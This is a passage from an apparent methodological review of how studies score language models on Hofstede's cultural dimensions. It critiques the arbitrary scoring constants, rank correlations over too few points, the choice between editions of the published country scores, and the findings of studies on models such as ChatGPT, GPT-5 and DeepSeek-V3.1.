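Spearman's rho is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's two ranks and n is the number of items. Here the squared differences add up to 10.5, so rho is 1 − 63/210 = 0.70, as Cao and colleagues report. The p-value is 0.12, which means that unrelated lists would show a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, about one time in eight.

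The manual lets researchers choose the constant C freely, so they could add 60 to the masculinity score. This leaves the differences between ChatGPT's masculinity scores for different countries unchanged, but it moves masculinity above power distance in ChatGPT's list and raises rho to 0.81. Subtracting 50 from individualism instead lowers rho to 0.37. Constants that other researchers have used produce an even wider range of rho values.

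| Constants added to ChatGPT's scores | Rho with the published US scores |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 60 on masculinity | 0.81 |
| −50 on individualism | 0.37 |
| Those that centred the 36 combinations of model and prompt | 0.60 |
| Those that anchored the medical students to Pakistan | −0.03 |

ChatGPT's answers are the same in every row. Someone who could choose all six constants could put the dimensions in any order and get any correlation from −1 to 1. So neither the 0.70 for the United States nor the low or negative correlations for other countries are evidence of how well ChatGPT's answers fit those countries.

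The table of scores in Cao and colleagues' paper may also have the labels for masculinity and uncertainty avoidance swapped. The paper seems to score answers in whole or half points. With two weights of 35, the masculinity formula can then produce only multiples of 17.5, but the masculinity row includes −40. All 14 values in the uncertainty avoidance row are multiples of 17.5, as masculinity scores would be. Swapped labels would explain both oddities. Exchanging them changes the correlation for the United States to 0.84, which is stronger than the published result but no more meaningful.

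### Too few points

Six points are also very few for a rank correlation. With six untied items, rho must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Statistical software often uses an approximation that is unreliable for such short lists. It gives the 0.81 in the table a p-value just below 0.05, so adding 60 to one score could turn a null result into one that looks significant enough to publish.

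Masoud and colleagues ranked countries on one dimension at a time, which avoided the problem with the constants. One reason they gave was that they didn't have the exact constants behind the published scores. They compared three regions (the United States, China and the Arab countries) using Kendall's tau. This statistic is based on the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, with a correction for ties.

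Three regions can be ranked in only six ways, so random answers produce the right ranking a sixth of the time. Over six dimensions, random answers have about a two in three chance of producing at least one perfect match, if the dimensions are independent. Without ties, tau can only be −1, −0.33, 0.33 or 1. The highest reported value, 0.82, means that two of the three pairs were in the right order and the third was tied. An average such as GPT-4's 0.11 gives hardly any information about whether the model can tell the regions apart.

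Four countries are also too few, because even a perfect ranking of four has a two-sided p-value of 0.08. With five countries, only a perfect ranking is significant. The correlation needed for significance falls to about 0.65 with ten countries, 0.45 with 20 and 0.36 with 30. According to *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, the manual's minimum is ten countries.

### Distances

Many studies measure how far a model's six scores are from a country's. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* sums the absolute differences and counts an average of 15 points or less per dimension as strong alignment. *CulFiT* uses the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, which penalises one large miss more than several small ones with the same total. For example, a model that is 60 points off on only one dimension and a model that is 10 points off on all six both have a summed distance of 60, but their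 Euclidean distances are 60 and about 24.

A distance has an advantage over a correlation because it reflects the size of the errors. But both kinds depend on C whenever they compare a model's score with a published one. The table shows how much, using summed distances recalculated from the data in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* for two 2025 models that answered in English with no country named.

| Constants | GPT-5 to US | GPT-5 to China | DeepSeek-V3.1 to US | DeepSeek-V3.1 to China |
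|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study's own | 77 | 223 | 76 | 245 |
| Fitted to the model's American and Chinese personas | 91 | 220 | 128 | 140 |
| Anchored to Pakistan with medical students | 166 | 176 | 268 | 230 |

The constants in the last row were not meant for language models, but the formulas allow them, and they make DeepSeek-V3.1 closer to China than to the United States. The constants in the middle row are easier to defend. For each dimension, the constant makes the average score of the model's American and Chinese personas equal the average of the two countries' published scores. With these constants, GPT-5 is still much closer to the United States than to China, but DeepSeek-V3.1 is closer to the United States by only 12 points, down from 169.

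Two countries are too few to fit the constants well, so the 12-point lead isn't reliable evidence either. But the original distances aren't enough to support the claim that DeepSeek-V3.1's default answers are clearly American. The same claim about GPT-5 looks better supported.

The constants cancel when both sides of a comparison use the same questionnaire and formulas. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* leaves them out because it compares groups with one another. Asseri and Asseri likewise used only differences between profiles, and ratios of those differences, to compare JEV's Saudi and American personas.

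### Ranking many countries on one dimension

A rank correlation for each dimension across many countries solves more of these problems than any other single measure. It depends only on the order of the countries, so it is unaffected by adding a constant to every score or by stretching the scale in a way that preserves that order.

Monrouxe and colleagues correlated the scores of their medical students and trainees with the published scores, using 14 or 15 countries for each dimension. The correlations were 0.78 for indulgence, 0.71 for individualism and 0.57 for power distance, all significant. They were 0.25 for long-term orientation and near zero for masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. Japan ranked first on masculinity in the published scores and last among the students and trainees. A single figure for all six dimensions would have hidden the differences between them. Since human respondents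 also failed to reproduce the published masculinity scores, a model that fails to do so is not necessarily worse than people.

Rank correlations don't measure the size of differences. Two models could rank the countries identically even if one lowered its indulgence score for China by 5 points and the other by 117. The tester should therefore report the differences too. One way is to subtract each dimension's average across all the countries from every score on that dimension, separately for the model and the published figures, and then compare the results.

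The method also needs one set of answers per country, which usually means cultural prompting. Default answers give a model only one score per dimension, and a single score cannot be ranked. To place it among the published scores, the tester has to choose a constant, which is an assumption that the data cannot fully check. A tester who wants to avoid this assumption can compare the default answers with those the same model gives as each country's persona. This comparison shows which persona the default answers resemble, but does not show which country's real respondents they resemble.

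A workable procedure is this:

1. Check the answer codes against the official form, and apply the weights in the first table above with every C at zero.
2. Run the questionnaire for at least ten named countries that have published scores, and preferably 20 or more.
3. Compute a rank correlation across the countries for each dimension separately, and report how many countries it rests on. With six tests at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in four, so a lone significant dimension deserves suspicion.
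4. Subtract each dimension's average across the countries from both sets of scores, and report how far the remaining differences are from the published ones, in points.
5. To place the default answers, choose the C for each dimension that makes the model's average over all the personas equal the published average for the same countries. Repeat the comparison with other reasonable constants, such as ones anchored to a single country, and name a nearest country only if it stays the same.
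6. Do not correlate the six dimensions within one country, however good the number looks.

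## Choosing the human scores to compare with

Most studies compare a model's scores with the published country scores. Gerlach and Eriksson point out that these scores do not come from any of the revised versions of Hofstede's questionnaire, so they do not summarise people's answers to the VSM 2013, even though both carry his name. *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* mistakenly credits all six dimensions to Hofstede's 1980 questionnaire, which covered only four.

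A tester therefore compares a model's answers to one set of questions with people's answers to a different set, and many of the people's answers date from around 1970.

### Where the published scores come from

Two sets of country scores are freely available online, and they differ. Komisarof and Akaliyski traced both to their sources in *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (2025). Geert Hofstede's website keeps the scores from his last book, published in 2010. The Culture Factor, the consultancy that once worked with him, replaced two of the six dimensions in October 2023.

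| Dimension | Geert Hofstede's website | The Culture Factor since October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| PDI, MAS, UAI | IBM surveys of 1967–1973, later surveys of other groups, experts' estimates | The same scores |
| IDV | The same sources as above | A survey of 2015 for 55 countries, the World Values Survey (WVS) for 47 more |
| LTO | WVS, 2005–2009 | The 2015 survey and the WVS, with different questions |
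| IVR | WVS, 2005–2009 | The same scores |

Four of the six American scores in the first column describe IBM employees around 1970, and the other two describe a sample of the general public more than 30 years later. The evidence is thinner for some other countries. In 2001 Hofstede relaxed his minimum sample size and added ten countries with between 56 and 132 respondents each. Some scores are what Hofstede called informed estimates, which came from people who knew the country rather than from a survey.

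Hofstede argued that the age of the data matters little because values change in parallel. If every country becomes more individualist by the same proportion, their order stays the same. Gerlach and Eriksson cite a 2012 meta-analysis that partly supports him. Later surveys reproduced his country differences fairly closely, though less closely as the years passed. They add that studies that failed to reproduce the scores may have had trouble getting published, which would make the match look better than it is.

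### Comparing like with like

Hofstede wrote in 2013 that valid comparisons need matched samples, meaning groups of people who are similar in every measurable respect except nationality. This is a stricter condition than using recent data. His own respondents all worked for IBM, in the same seven kinds of job. Other researchers have compared only schoolteachers, or only middle managers, across countries.

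Hofstede's cautionary example was a study by Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa. They translated an earlier version of the questionnaire, the VSM 94, into Arabic and gave it to 329 students from seven Arab societies at the University of Sharjah in the United Arab Emirates. When Fischer wrote to him about it in 2006, Hofstede replied that he hoped they had matched groups in other countries, but they had none. Six years later they published the students' average scores next to the IBM scores for the Arab region, found that the two differed, and called the article "In for a surprise". Hofstede answered that only agreement between the scores would have been surprising, because students in 2006 and IBM employees in 1970 differ in far more than nationality.

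He thought the data still had some value because the seven groups of students matched one another. He compared the groups and found, for instance, that the Syrians scored highest on power distance and the Egyptians lowest.

The IBM scores for the Arab region are a weak reference. They rest on 79 respondents from 1967–1969 and 62 from 1971–1973, or about 20 people for each of the seven countries covered (Egypt, Iraq, Kuwait, Lebanon, Libya, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates). In 1980 Hofstede considered the national samples too small to use, and he later pooled them into one region. Masoud and colleagues include the Arab countries as one of their three regions, so a claim about how well a model represents several hundred million people may only describe how well it matches 141 IBM employees. The Culture Factor gave several Arab countries new scores in May 2022, so a tester should check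 which scores a spreadsheet contains.

Matched samples can misrepresent a country even when they are large. IBM's employees were mostly well educated and middle class. Komisarof and Akaliyski note that a middle-class person in France is close to the average French person, whereas the Indian middle class is roughly the richest 5 per cent of the country. Matching made the comparison between France and India fairer, but made the Indian score a poor description of Indians in general.

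Cultural prompting is the closest equivalent to matched sampling for a language model. The prompts "You are an average person from Japan" and "You are an average person from China" differ by one word, and the same model answers both, so the two sets of answers are almost automatically matched. But the model may answer as an elderly Japanese person and a young Chinese one, which would mix age with nationality in the comparison. Asseri and Asseri found that age could change one model's answers as much as nationality did. Specifying the same age, sex, schooling and occupation in every prompt removes most of this problem.

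A tester can fairly compare the differences between such personas with the differences between countries, because Hofstede expected new groups to reproduce those differences but not the scores themselves. To match the reference sample, a tester could go further and ask the model to answer as an IBM systems engineer in 1970. But that would test how well the model imitates a workforce that has since retired, which few people concerned about cultural bias want to know.

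Answering the same prompts doesn't make two models matched samples. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 come from different countries, but they probably also differ in size, training text and post-training. We therefore can't attribute a gap between their scores to their developers' nationality, just as we couldn't attribute a gap between a Syrian student and an Egyptian engineer to nationality.

Default answers, given when the prompt names no country or persona, are the hardest to compare with human scores. The model has no age, job or nationality to match, so no human group is its proper counterpart. By Hofstede's rule, placing a default score among the published country scores repeats the mistake made with the Sharjah students. The comparison can still be useful as a rough indication, but it cannot support a precise claim about whose values the model has.

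### When people answered the VSM 2013

The most direct human comparison for a model's VSM 2013 answers would be people's answers to the same questionnaire. Gerlach and Eriksson collected such answers in 2019 and 2020 as part of a larger survey on social norms. They had 22,863 respondents in 57 countries, with a median of 377 per country. Nearly four in five were students, and the average age was 25. The survey included 12 of the VSM's 24 value questions, enough to score individualism, power distance and indulgence.

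They asked whether the countries' scores on these scales agreed with the published ones, and whether the four questions in each scale belonged together. To check the second point they used Cronbach's alpha, the measure of how closely a scale's questions move together. For questions converted to a common scale, it depends only on the number of questions, k, and the average correlation between pairs of them, r:

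alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With four questions, an alpha of 0.70, the customary minimum, requires an average correlation of about 0.37. The last column of the table gives the average correlations that the full-sample alphas imply.

| Dimension | Correlation with published scores | Countries compared | Alpha, all respondents | Alpha, female students aged 18–28 | Implied average correlation between questions |
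|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDV | 0.23 | 51 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| PDI | 0.17 | 51 | −0.71 | −0.34 | −0.12 |
| IVR | 0.28 | 48 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.10 |

Both results were poor. Gerlach and Eriksson wanted correlations above 0.60 with the published scores, and the confidence intervals for all three correlations include zero. Newer human scores hardly helped. The correlation rose to 0.41 for individualism but fell to 0.14 for power distance when the comparison used estimates based on studies from 2000 to 2010.

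Single questions sometimes matched the published scores better than whole scales did. Countries where people objected to having two bosses tended to have high published power distance (a correlation of 0.54). Of the four power distance questions, only this one resembles a question from the original IBM survey. But the home-life question, which also clearly derives from that survey, correlated at −0.20 with published individualism, slightly in the wrong direction.

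Researchers were arguing about the VSM's consistency before the 2013 version. In 2001, Paul Spector, Cary Cooper and Kate Sparks published results for the VSM 94 from 23 countries. The alphas were generally poor, and some were negative. According to Gerlach and Eriksson, Hofstede replied in 2002 that the country scores were known to be valid, so the scales behind them had to be reliable, and that badly matched samples might explain the low alphas. Spector and Cooper then controlled for respondents' demographics and found no improvement.

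Hofstede is right that a measure consisting mostly of noise cannot predict much. But his argument assumes that the questionnaire in use gives valid scores, and evidence from an earlier version with different questions cannot establish that. The VSM 2013 manual says that the reliability of its new scores can't be proven in advance. Gerlach and Eriksson tested the assumption for three dimensions and found that it did not hold. To address the matching objection, they also recalculated the alphas for 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28, a fairly uniform group. All three alphas rose, but none came near 0.70.

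The study's obvious weakness is its use of students. Eight of the 12 questions concern jobs or bosses, and many respondents had little experience of either. Students in big cities may also differ less between countries than their compatriots do. But the four indulgence questions have nothing to do with work and did only a little better. Gerlach and Eriksson also compared their samples with the nationally representative WVS on a different topic, how much people value autonomy. The two surveys correlated at 0.65 across 46 countries, so the students reflected national differences on at least one topic.

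Scores from other students have matched the published ones better. In Monrouxe and colleagues' study of medical students and trainees, the correlations on the same three dimensions were between 0.57 and 0.78. The participants shared a profession, in line with Hofstede's preference for matched samples, but they came from only 14 or 15 countries per dimension, so the correlations are much less precise. The two studies don't settle whether closer matching would make the questionnaire reproduce the published scores.

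The low correlations change what counts as a good result for a model. If a model perfectly reproduced the answers of Gerlach and Eriksson's respondents in each country, its individualism scores would correlate with the published ones at only 0.23, and a typical paper would report that it had failed to capture national culture. A model that reached 0.80 would agree with the published scores far better than those respondents did, possibly because it had learned the scores themselves or the many textbook descriptions of countries based on them.

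Gerlach and Eriksson recommend replacing the VSM 2013 with other instruments. A tester who keeps the VSM 2013 can use their public data as a second human reference for the three dimensions the data cover. If a model's personas agree with the published scores but not with people who answered the same questions, the model has probably learned Hofstede's theory rather than how people respond.

### The revision of October 2023

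On 16 October 2023, The Culture Factor replaced its scores for individualism and long-term orientation. The American individualism score fell from 91 in the older version of The Culture Factor's *Country Comparison tool* to 60. Japan, which used to rank just above the middle of 76 countries and regions on individualism, now scores 62.

The new individualism scores come from work by Michael Minkov, Hofstede's former collaborator. *A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension* (2017) introduced the index, based on a survey of 52,974 people from 56 countries in samples designed to represent national populations. Later work added countries from the WVS.

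The Culture Factor offers two explanations for the American drop. Inequality has grown in the United States compared with countries such as Sweden and the Netherlands, and the original IBM sample consisted mostly of white Americans, who still score as more individualist than Hispanic Americans. A third reason, more important for testing a language model, is that the questions changed completely. Hofstede asked what people wanted from a job, while Minkov's seven questions include whether respondents like telling others what to do, care about fame, follow religious rules strictly and arrive on time. The scores for the 47 countries added from the WVS are based on whether people consider homosexuality, abortion and divorce justifiable.

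The current individualism scores reflect attitudes to topics such as divorce and punctuality, which the VSM 2013 does not cover. Its individualism questions cover preferences about job security and interesting work, so a researcher who compares a model's VSM answers with the current scores is comparing answers to different questions.

Komisarof and Akaliyski think the new scores still have advantages. They come from better samples, predict outcomes such as the rule of law and political freedom more closely, and remove some oddities, such as India scoring as more individualist than Greece. But Minkov and his colleagues admitted that parts of their measure were "not strongly convincing", and the most individualist country is Sweden in one of its two data sources and the Netherlands in the other. Komisarof and Akaliyski could not agree with each other on whether Japan really is as individualist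 as the United States. Akaliyski, who thinks Japan is far more individualist than people assume, has worked closely with Minkov.

Gert Jan Hofstede, who maintains his father's website, rejects this mixture of old and new scores. In *Launching new Hofstede culture comparison tool*, he argues that the new individualism is a different concept under an old name and does not belong beside Hofstede's other dimensions. He considers the changes to long-term orientation less serious, but finds it implausible that Americans resemble Russians on that dimension, as the new scores imply.

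The old and new individualism scores correlate at 0.75 across 58 countries, high enough to keep the broad ranking similar, but the countries that dominate research on language models are among those whose scores changed most. The University of Sussex's *New Global Study debunks East vs West Cultural Stereotypes*, a summary of later research, reports that the old scores overstate individualism by 27 points in English-speaking Western countries and collectivism by 22 points in East Asia. Together, these errors would inflate the average gap between the two groups by 49 points.

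The choice of edition can therefore create or remove a bias without any change in the model:

- Suppose a model's default individualism score is 90. With the old scores, its nearest neighbours include the United States (91) and the United Kingdom (89), and the natural headline is that the model is American. In the current version of The Culture Factor's *Country Comparison tool*, Denmark has 89. The same answers now look Danish, and 30 points more individualist than Americans.
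- Suppose another model scores 40 points higher on individualism as an American than as a Japanese person. The old scores would count that as getting the direction right. By the new ones, the model has repeated a stereotype.
- In the previous section, GPT-5 scored 93 points lower on individualism as a Chinese person than as an American, 22 points more than the old published gap of 71. With the American score at 60 and a scale that starts at 0, no country can be more than 60 points below the United States, so GPT-5 would now overshoot by at least 33.

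Revisions to the human scores also change the measured distance between a model and a country. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* counts alignment as strong when the differences across six dimensions total no more than 90 points, and the revision of the American individualism score alone can add a third of that.

For a VSM 2013 test, the older individualism scores are the more defensible main reference, because they at least measure what people want from work. Repeating the comparison with the new scores takes little extra work, and if the nearest country changes between editions, it should not be reported as a finding. The report should name the edition as well as the download date. The date alone may not show which scores were used, because a technical error put an older set back on The Culture Factor's website in the first week of March 2025.

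### Whether a country's average is the right target

Even perfect country scores would describe only averages. *Does Country Equate with Culture?* (Taras, Steel and Kirkman, 2016) combined 558 studies that measured Hofstede's first four dimensions or close equivalents. It found that only 16 to 21 per cent of the variation was between countries, and the rest was within countries.

Their data points were averages of groups, such as a sample of nurses or students, so most of the differences between individuals had already cancelled out. Among single respondents, an even larger share of the variation lies within countries, which is why Hofstede's figure for nationality was only 4.2 per cent. Two countries differ widely if their averages on a question lie two standard deviations apart on the scale of country averages. Even then, if answers followed a normal distribution, a random person from the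 higher-scoring country would outscore a random person from the other only about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Other groupings sometimes explained more of the variation in scores than country did. Seven broad occupations accounted for about half the variation in power distance, more than twice as much as 32 countries and regions did. For masculinity, countries accounted for 18.5 per cent and occupations for 12.8 per cent. Taras and colleagues suggest that a lawyer in Manhattan may share more work values with a lawyer in Shanghai than with a construction worker a few blocks away. If so, a model that sounds "American" to a Chinese tester might just sound like a professional, and we could not tell which from the published scores.

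*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* criticizes survey averages for a different reason, arguing that what a group regards as its own culture often has nothing to do with its members' class or education. For example, Portuguese people of every level of schooling love fado music, and no breakdown of survey answers would show that. The paper also objects that a model judged by its closeness to survey results can fit at most one culture.

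The second objection is correct for default answers, because a model's single default score on each dimension cannot be close to the scores of both Denmark and Egypt. It is weaker against cultural prompting, where the same model can answer differently for each country. The fado example shows that culture includes more than values, which Hofstede would not have denied. But the paper's proposed alternative is a test of short factual questions written by people who grew up in Portugal, and this measures knowledge rather than values. A model could name Portugal's first king and still advise a Portuguese employee to confront the boss as an American might.

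A second criticism from 2026 is that comparing models with countries is useful but not enough. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) put 47 questions from the European Social Survey to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek. They measured how closely each model's answers agreed with those of each of 50,116 respondents in 30 countries. Each respondent gets a separate alignment score, so the method avoids country averages.

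Agreement was higher for people with more education and more comfortable incomes, and 0.051 lower for Muslims than for Protestants on a scale from 0 to 1. A national average hides these differences, so a model could come close to a country's mean while matching the answers of its graduates and almost nobody else.

But differences between countries remained. The gap between Sweden, where agreement was highest, and Bulgaria, where it was lowest, was 0.090, wider than the gap between any two groups within a single social category. When Wightman and colleagues reweighted the samples to give every country a similar mix of ages, incomes, religions and so on, the differences between countries barely shrank. A respondent's country alone explained between 7.3 and 27.8 per cent of the variation in agreement, depending on the model, which was at least about as much as 15 social and demographic characteristics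 explained together. Country and these characteristics combined explained the most, up to 42.8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

This is the best evidence for keeping countries in such tests, though it may be weaker for Hofstede's questionnaire than for the survey as a whole. The 47 questions include political subjects such as European unification and the rights of same-sex couples, where national debates shape opinion. On the 21 questions about personal values, country explained much less for most of the models. The VSM 2013 looks more like these personal questions, since it asks about work, free time and happiness. However, all 30 countries were in or close to Europe, and a worldwide sample might give countries more weight.

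There are also practical reasons to keep national averages. Schools, laws and much of the media still follow national borders, and Taras and colleagues accept that national averages suit questions about things that exist only at national level. Comparable figures by occupation or class don't exist for most of the world. Testers can reasonably use country averages to check whether a model's personas differ in roughly the way that countries do, provided they also compare the spread of answers within each country. But country averages are a bad target for training, because a model can move closer to them while losing the differences between people. When Zhang, Xu and Zhang retrained models on survey answers, the models moved closer to the people they were meant to represent but ended up giving the same reply for nearly everyone.

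## What the questionnaire studies found

Studies that measure language models on Hofstede's dimensions agree that naming a country in the prompt moves a model's answers only part of the way towards that country's, and that the fit is much better for some countries than for others. They disagree about how American the answers are when the prompt names no country, partly because some of the results are weaker than they look and partly because the studies use different methods.

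### Early results for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2

In 2023, Cao and colleagues asked ChatGPT about five cultures: American, Chinese, German, Japanese and Spanish. They put the VSM questions in the third person ("For an average Chinese, ...") and repeated each one until the model chose an option. They used two English phrasings for every culture, plus a version in the local language for the four non-American ones.

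Their main result, that ChatGPT agreed best with American culture, rests on a correlation of 0.70 across six dimensions, and that correlation changes with the arbitrary constants. Every prompt also named a country, so the result describes ChatGPT playing an average American and is not evidence about its default answers.

The paper also claims that English prompts flatten the differences between cultures and pull the answers towards American values. This claim compares ChatGPT's scores with one another, so the constants cancel and the published scores can be used to check it. By those scores, English did not flatten the differences. Across the four non-American cultures, the gap between the highest and lowest score averages 71 points per dimension in the local languages, 70 with the first English phrasing and 93 with the second, which begins "In the Chinese culture setting" or the equivalent.

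Prompting in English brings the other cultures' scores closer to American values with only one of the two phrasings. Measured from the American persona in the first phrasing, their scores are on average 190 points away in English and 293 in the local languages. Measured from the American persona in the second phrasing, they are 259 points away in English and 236 in the local languages. Since the effect reverses when the English prompt changes by a few words, it isn't a general property of English. Language can still change single answers. ChatGPT rated time for home life as of utmost importance to an average Japanese person when asked in English, and of moderate importance when asked in Japanese.

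In *CDEval*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) replaced the questionnaire because they thought 24 questions were too few. GPT-4 generated 2,953 everyday situations, each with two options at opposite ends of one dimension, and people checked them. The situations cover seven areas of life, including family, work and lifestyle. Wang and colleagues gave them to 17 models in three phrasings, with the options in both orders, and scored how often each model chose the option at the high end of the dimension. Most models leaned towards equality over hierarchy and cooperation over competition, and also towards long-term planning and enjoyment. They showed no clear lean on individualism or uncertainty avoidance.

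When GPT-3.5 was compared with countries, its results in English, German and Chinese were all closest to those of the United States. The similarity in English was 0.78, where 1 means identical. The calculation divides the published country scores by 100 and compares them with the shares of options chosen. This is valid only if choosing the individualist option in 60 per cent of GPT-4's situations is equivalent to a country score of 60. Nothing establishes that equivalence, so the match with the United States has little support.

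GPT-4's choices varied by area of life. It chose the individualist option in 62 per cent of lifestyle situations but only 44 per cent of work situations, and the cautious option in 59 per cent of wellness situations but 27 per cent of family situations. All four individualism questions in the VSM 2013 concern an ideal job, so a model's score on them may be a poor guide to its advice on other subjects.

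Masoud and colleagues published their results in 2025 but tested older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They asked each VSM question without a persona and with an English instruction to act like a person from the United States, China or an Arab country, five times in each condition. They ranked the three regions on each dimension and counted how often a model put a region in the wrong place. With personas, GPT-4 misplaced the United States and the Arab countries on all six dimensions, but China on only two.

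They concluded that GPT-4 had a better grasp of Chinese culture, and suggested that developers might have done less adversarial safety testing in Chinese. That suggestion doesn't fit well, since GPT-4's answers as a Chinese persona were in English. Chance is a simpler explanation. A random order puts a given region in the right place a third of the time. If the dimensions are independent, it would place China correctly on at least four of six dimensions about one time in ten, and misplace the United States on all six about one time in eleven. With three models and three regions, a couple of such results would not be surprising.

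The findings that ChatGPT is culturally American and that GPT-4 understands China better than America seem to contradict each other, but neither is solid enough for the contradiction to need explaining.

### Which dimensions the models reproduce

The largest of these studies, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), avoids the main statistical problems by correlating scores across countries, one dimension at a time. It tested ten models between November 2024 and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model answered the 24 VSM questions and 39 from the World Values Survey (WVS) for 11 countries and in 11 languages, 12 times per prompt, giving 332,640 answers in total. Native speakers corrected the translations.

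The study used four kinds of prompt. The first asked only the question, in the local language. Its answers were unusable because models switched between replying as people and as machines. GPT-4, for example, sometimes rated leisure as very important and sometimes as not at all important, on the grounds that an AI doesn't need any. The second prompt asked for the perspective of "a human" in the local language. The third named a nationality in the local language, and the fourth named one in English.

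The table gives the average correlations between the ten models' scores and the published country scores. The last column repeats the results of Monrouxe and colleagues for medical students and trainees.

| Dimension | "A human", local language | Nationality, local language | Nationality, English | Medical students and trainees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDV | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| IVR | 0.02 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
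| PDI | −0.04 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| LTO | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| MAS | −0.07 | 0.06 | 0.37 | Near zero |
| UAI | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.35 | Near zero |

A single correlation across 11 countries must reach about 0.60 to be significant. On average, the models reached that level on three dimensions, and only when the prompt named the nationality in English. The medical students did well on the same three. The two sets of countries differ, but language models and medical students are unlikely to fail on the same dimensions for unrelated reasons. Problems with the questionnaire or the published scores probably explain at least part of the failure on masculinity and uncertainty avoidance.

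The models also differed widely from one another, which the averages don't show. On long-term orientation, with the nationality named in English, GPT-4o scored 0.82 and GPT-4 scored −0.02. Individualism was the only dimension on which all ten models came close to the 0.60 mark or far exceeded it.

Even on individualism, where the models ranked the countries in the right order, they overstated the gap between the United States and Japan. The study reports scores as fractions of the theoretical range. Converted back to points, its scores put the American personas about 80 points above the Chinese ones, near the published gap of 71, and about 75 points above the Japanese ones, compared with a published gap of 45. The Culture Factor's revised scores put Japan level with the United States, and by that standard the models reproduced a stereotype about Japan.

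The models' errors on long-term orientation are more specific. China and Iran are 73 points apart in the published scores but only about 16 apart in the models' English answers. National pride, which lowers the score, seems to be one cause. In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, the models expressed the most pride when they answered as Indians and Chinese, much as Asseri and Asseri found with JEV's Saudi personas. Models apparently associate strong patriotism with people outside the West, whether or not their answers on thrift or perseverance raise the score.

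*The American Ghost in the Machine* also reports that on ten of the 24 questions, the average answers of all 56 combinations of model and persona were within about one point of each other. A difference between two countries on a dimension therefore usually came from one or two questions. Masculinity scores hardly varied except in the DeepSeek models, and Japan consistently scored low, although its published score is by far the highest of the six countries.

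### How far naming a country moves the answers

*LLMs and Cultural Values* found that naming a nationality in the prompt did more to bring models' answers closer to those of people from that country than switching the prompt's language did. On Hofstede's Values Survey Module (VSM), doing both was less effective than naming the nationality in English. Prompt language changed the answers about as much as nationality did, but the changes from language were mostly unrelated to the differences between people in the corresponding countries.

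The study's best-known finding is that models lean towards a few countries whatever the prompt. This finding comes from the WVS questions. The VSM data could not show this, because a comparison across dimensions would depend on the constants. After dropping questions with little variation, the study kept 23 WVS questions and correlated the models' answers with the average answers of people in each country. These are the results for personas in English, averaged over the ten models.

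| Persona | Agreement with people in that country | Agreement with Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| German | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Japanese | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Arab (compared with Egyptians) | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Russian | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Chinese | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| Iranian | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Brazilian | 0.40 | 0.76 |
| Turkish | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Indian | 0.20 | 0.72 |

When a model was prompted to answer as an Indian, its answers agreed far better with those of Americans than with those of Indians. Agreement with Egyptians (0.34) was also higher than with Indians. Naming a country in the prompt raised agreement with that country by an average of 0.16 compared with naming another. This effect was too small to overcome the lean towards the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan, which appeared in all ten models.

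This is strong evidence, but of something narrower than a general cultural lean. The lean towards four countries may largely be a lean towards social tolerance, which Hofstede's questionnaire does not cover. Ten of the 23 questions ask whether acts such as abortion, suicide or casual sex can be justified. The researchers included them because countries differ most on these subjects. The models gave tolerant answers to these questions and fairly neutral answers on most other subjects. For example, they rated homosexuality as highly justifiable for nearly every country, although people's ratings varied more on this question than on any other.

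*The American Ghost in the Machine* measured how naming a country changed models' scores on Hofstede's dimensions. It tested eight models in English on six countries and summed the distances, in points, between their scores and the published ones. Naming the country reduced the total distance for seven models, including by 4 per cent for GPT-4.1 and 31 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1, but increased it by 27 per cent for Llama 3.1. The models' Indian, Japanese, Chinese and American personas moved 13 to 22 per cent closer to their countries' scores, while the Iranian personas moved slightly further away and the French ones 14 per cent further. When answering as French people, all eight models were closer to the United States than to France, by an average of 72 points.

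These percentages look less encouraging beside a simple yardstick. The study chose its constants so that the middle of the models' own scores fell at 50 on every dimension. Consider a blank profile that scores exactly 50 on all six. It contains no information about any country, but it still has a distance from each one:

| Country | Distance of the blank profile from the published scores |
|---|---|
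| India | 70 |
| Iran | 79 |
| France | 97 |
| United States | 109 |
| Japan | 141 |
| China | 159 |

The models' French personas were all farther from France than the blank profile was, at distances of 129 to 214 points. The Indian personas averaged 124 points from India, compared with 70 for the blank profile, and the American personas averaged 112 points from the United States, compared with 109. These distances may be partly due to badly chosen constants. A bad constant adds the same error to every persona's score on that dimension, so a model can get the differences between countries roughly right and still get every country's position wrong. Even so, a 20 per cent reduction in such a distance is a small improvement.

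*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* reached a similar result with ten American and Chinese models and 20 countries. Each model played an average person from every country in all 20 languages. The models' scores for different countries were close together, near the middle of most scales. India had the lowest raw error, but only because its published scores are close to the 20-country average.

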